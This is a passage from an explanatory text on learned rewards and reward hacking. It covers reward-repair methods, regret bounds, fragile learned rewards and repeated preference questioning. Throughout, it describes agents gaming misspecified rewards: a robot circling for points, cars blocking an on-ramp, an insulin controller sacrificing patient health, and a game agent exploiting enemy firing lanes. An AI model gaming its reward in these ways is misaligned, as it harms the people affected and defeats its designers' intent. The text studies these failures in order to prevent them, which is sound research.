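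Brown and colleagues state that the bound is safe only if the learned features capture what matters, the rankings are accurate and the sampling covers the plausible rewards. Their experiments mainly test whether the bound ranks policies correctly. Learned returns and game scores have different units, so their results tables can't show whether the true return lies above the bound 95 per cent of the time.

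More recent work tries to remove the incentive for reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward written by a designer and learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few expert demonstrations, and the algorithm updates the correction $g$.

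The designer of the coffee robot forgot the rug, so the written reward gives 6 points for crossing it and 4 for the detour, but the person prefers the detour. The correction can match this preference by lowering the reward for rug tiles or raising the reward for detour tiles. If it raises the reward for detour tiles by more than 1 point per move, the robot can earn points by driving in circles there. The method therefore favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour. Where the written reward already ranks two recordings correctly, the method tries to leave the rewards of both unchanged. These initial leanings weaken over the rounds in case the written reward is wrong in other ways.

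The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour. For example, rewarding average speed makes self-driving cars block a motorway on-ramp, because this stops slow traffic from joining. An insulin controller rewarded too heavily for saving money sacrifices the patient's health. A program answered the comparisons by making noisy choices based on the true reward.

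This study's baselines separate the sources of the gain better than the other studies' baselines do. One baseline used the written reward and kept the agent close to the reference policy, without asking any questions. The repair method outperformed it, which suggests that comparisons helped beyond the effect of staying close to that policy. Another baseline learned the entire reward from comparisons. The repair method matched or outperformed it on every task and generally needed fewer comparisons, so starting from the written reward was also useful. The choice of questions and the rule for fitting the correction mattered as well, since other ways of repairing the same rewards usually did worse.

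These tests used three random seeds per method and measured average true return in the training environment. That return includes harms such as poor health, but a large gain elsewhere could hide them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, after unlimited rounds, the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. The reference policy may itself be unsafe, though, so this doesn't guarantee a safe policy. The proof assumes that people judge by regret and never make mistakes, and that the comparisons cover everything the two policies might do. The experiments used noisy answers based on return, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

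### Low error can go with high regret

Developers often check a learned reward by how well it fits the data. Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error on the training data doesn't ensure low regret. The average error weights each behaviour by how often it appears in the data, so a reward can have low error and still overrate rare behaviours, which an agent optimizing that reward looks for.

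A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose the parcel robot chooses one route from a list. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the error in the learned return, and let $p$ be the share of the data taken up by the rarest route. The robot picks the route with the highest learned return. To prefer a worse route to the best one, it must overrate the first or underrate the second, and the regret can't exceed the two errors added together. Since each route makes up at least a share $p$ of the data,

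$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

If the rarest route makes up one in 10,000 recordings and the average error is 0.01 points, the regret can be as high as 100 points. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 point would require an average error below 0.0001 points. If a route never appears in the data, no average error is small enough to guarantee this.

Strict tiebreaking gives some protection against overrated routes because it considers only reward functions that rate the demonstrated route at least as high as every other route in the old building, including unrecorded ones. If the person acted optimally, an overrated route can't displace the demonstrated one in that building. This protection is lost in a new building if the demonstrated route doesn't exist there, which may be the case.

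McKinney and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe a related failure. A reward learned from comparisons may work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail when a new agent trains on it. This may be because the comparisons depend on where the first agent went. If the first coffee robot soon stopped going behind the sofa, later comparisons contain almost no recordings from there, and the reward behind the sofa can be wrong without affecting that robot. A new robot that starts by exploring behind the sofa may find and exploit the error, which a test using only the first robot would miss.

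An earlier version of Brown and colleagues' method also led to reward hacking. In *Beam Rider*, the agent learned to move left and right between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it survived for a very long time.

### Does asking more questions during training solve this?

If people keep comparing recordings while the agent trains, any behaviour it exploits should soon appear in those recordings. Several results support this. In *Breakout*, Brown and colleagues added a recording of the excellent player, ranked above the original data, and one of the idle player, ranked below it.

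| *Breakout* player | True score | Lower bound before | Lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

In *Seaquest*, adding one ranked recording of idle play corrected the mistake. In both games, the cautious bound alone had not been enough, and the improvement came from new comparisons that targeted the error. The rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired over several rounds could also reliably train new agents from different random seeds. McKinney and colleagues' work suggests this kind of test is needed.

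But more comparisons don't always bring steady improvement. In the reward-repair experiments, the performance of several rival methods fluctuated or declined as they received more of them. A small change in the reward can greatly change what the best policy does. The researchers could see these effects on performance because they knew the true reward. A developer who doesn't know it couldn't tell whether the latest round of comparisons had made the agent better or worse.

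When agents trained on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated on the insulin task. Longer training may have let the agent reach behaviour that the preference comparisons hadn't covered, so a repair that works for one amount of training may not work for more.

Repeated questioning is also a slow way to find rare errors. If a reward function scores 30 behaviours too highly and the agent discovers them one at a time, people need at least 30 rounds to correct them. A person can correct a mistake only after the agent has made or proposed it, as in Amin and colleagues' repeated IRL. In a simulator this only takes time, but a robot in a home may do damage before anyone objects. If people can't see the harm, as with hidden error messages, further questions reinforce the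 wrong behaviour.

The robot in the 2017 experiment could not have learned what to do about lava from any number of questions about dirt and grass. Its designer could have added lava to simulated recordings, but only after thinking of it. Otherwise, the robot has to detect that its remaining candidate reward functions disagree about the new terrain, avoid that terrain for now, and ask about it.
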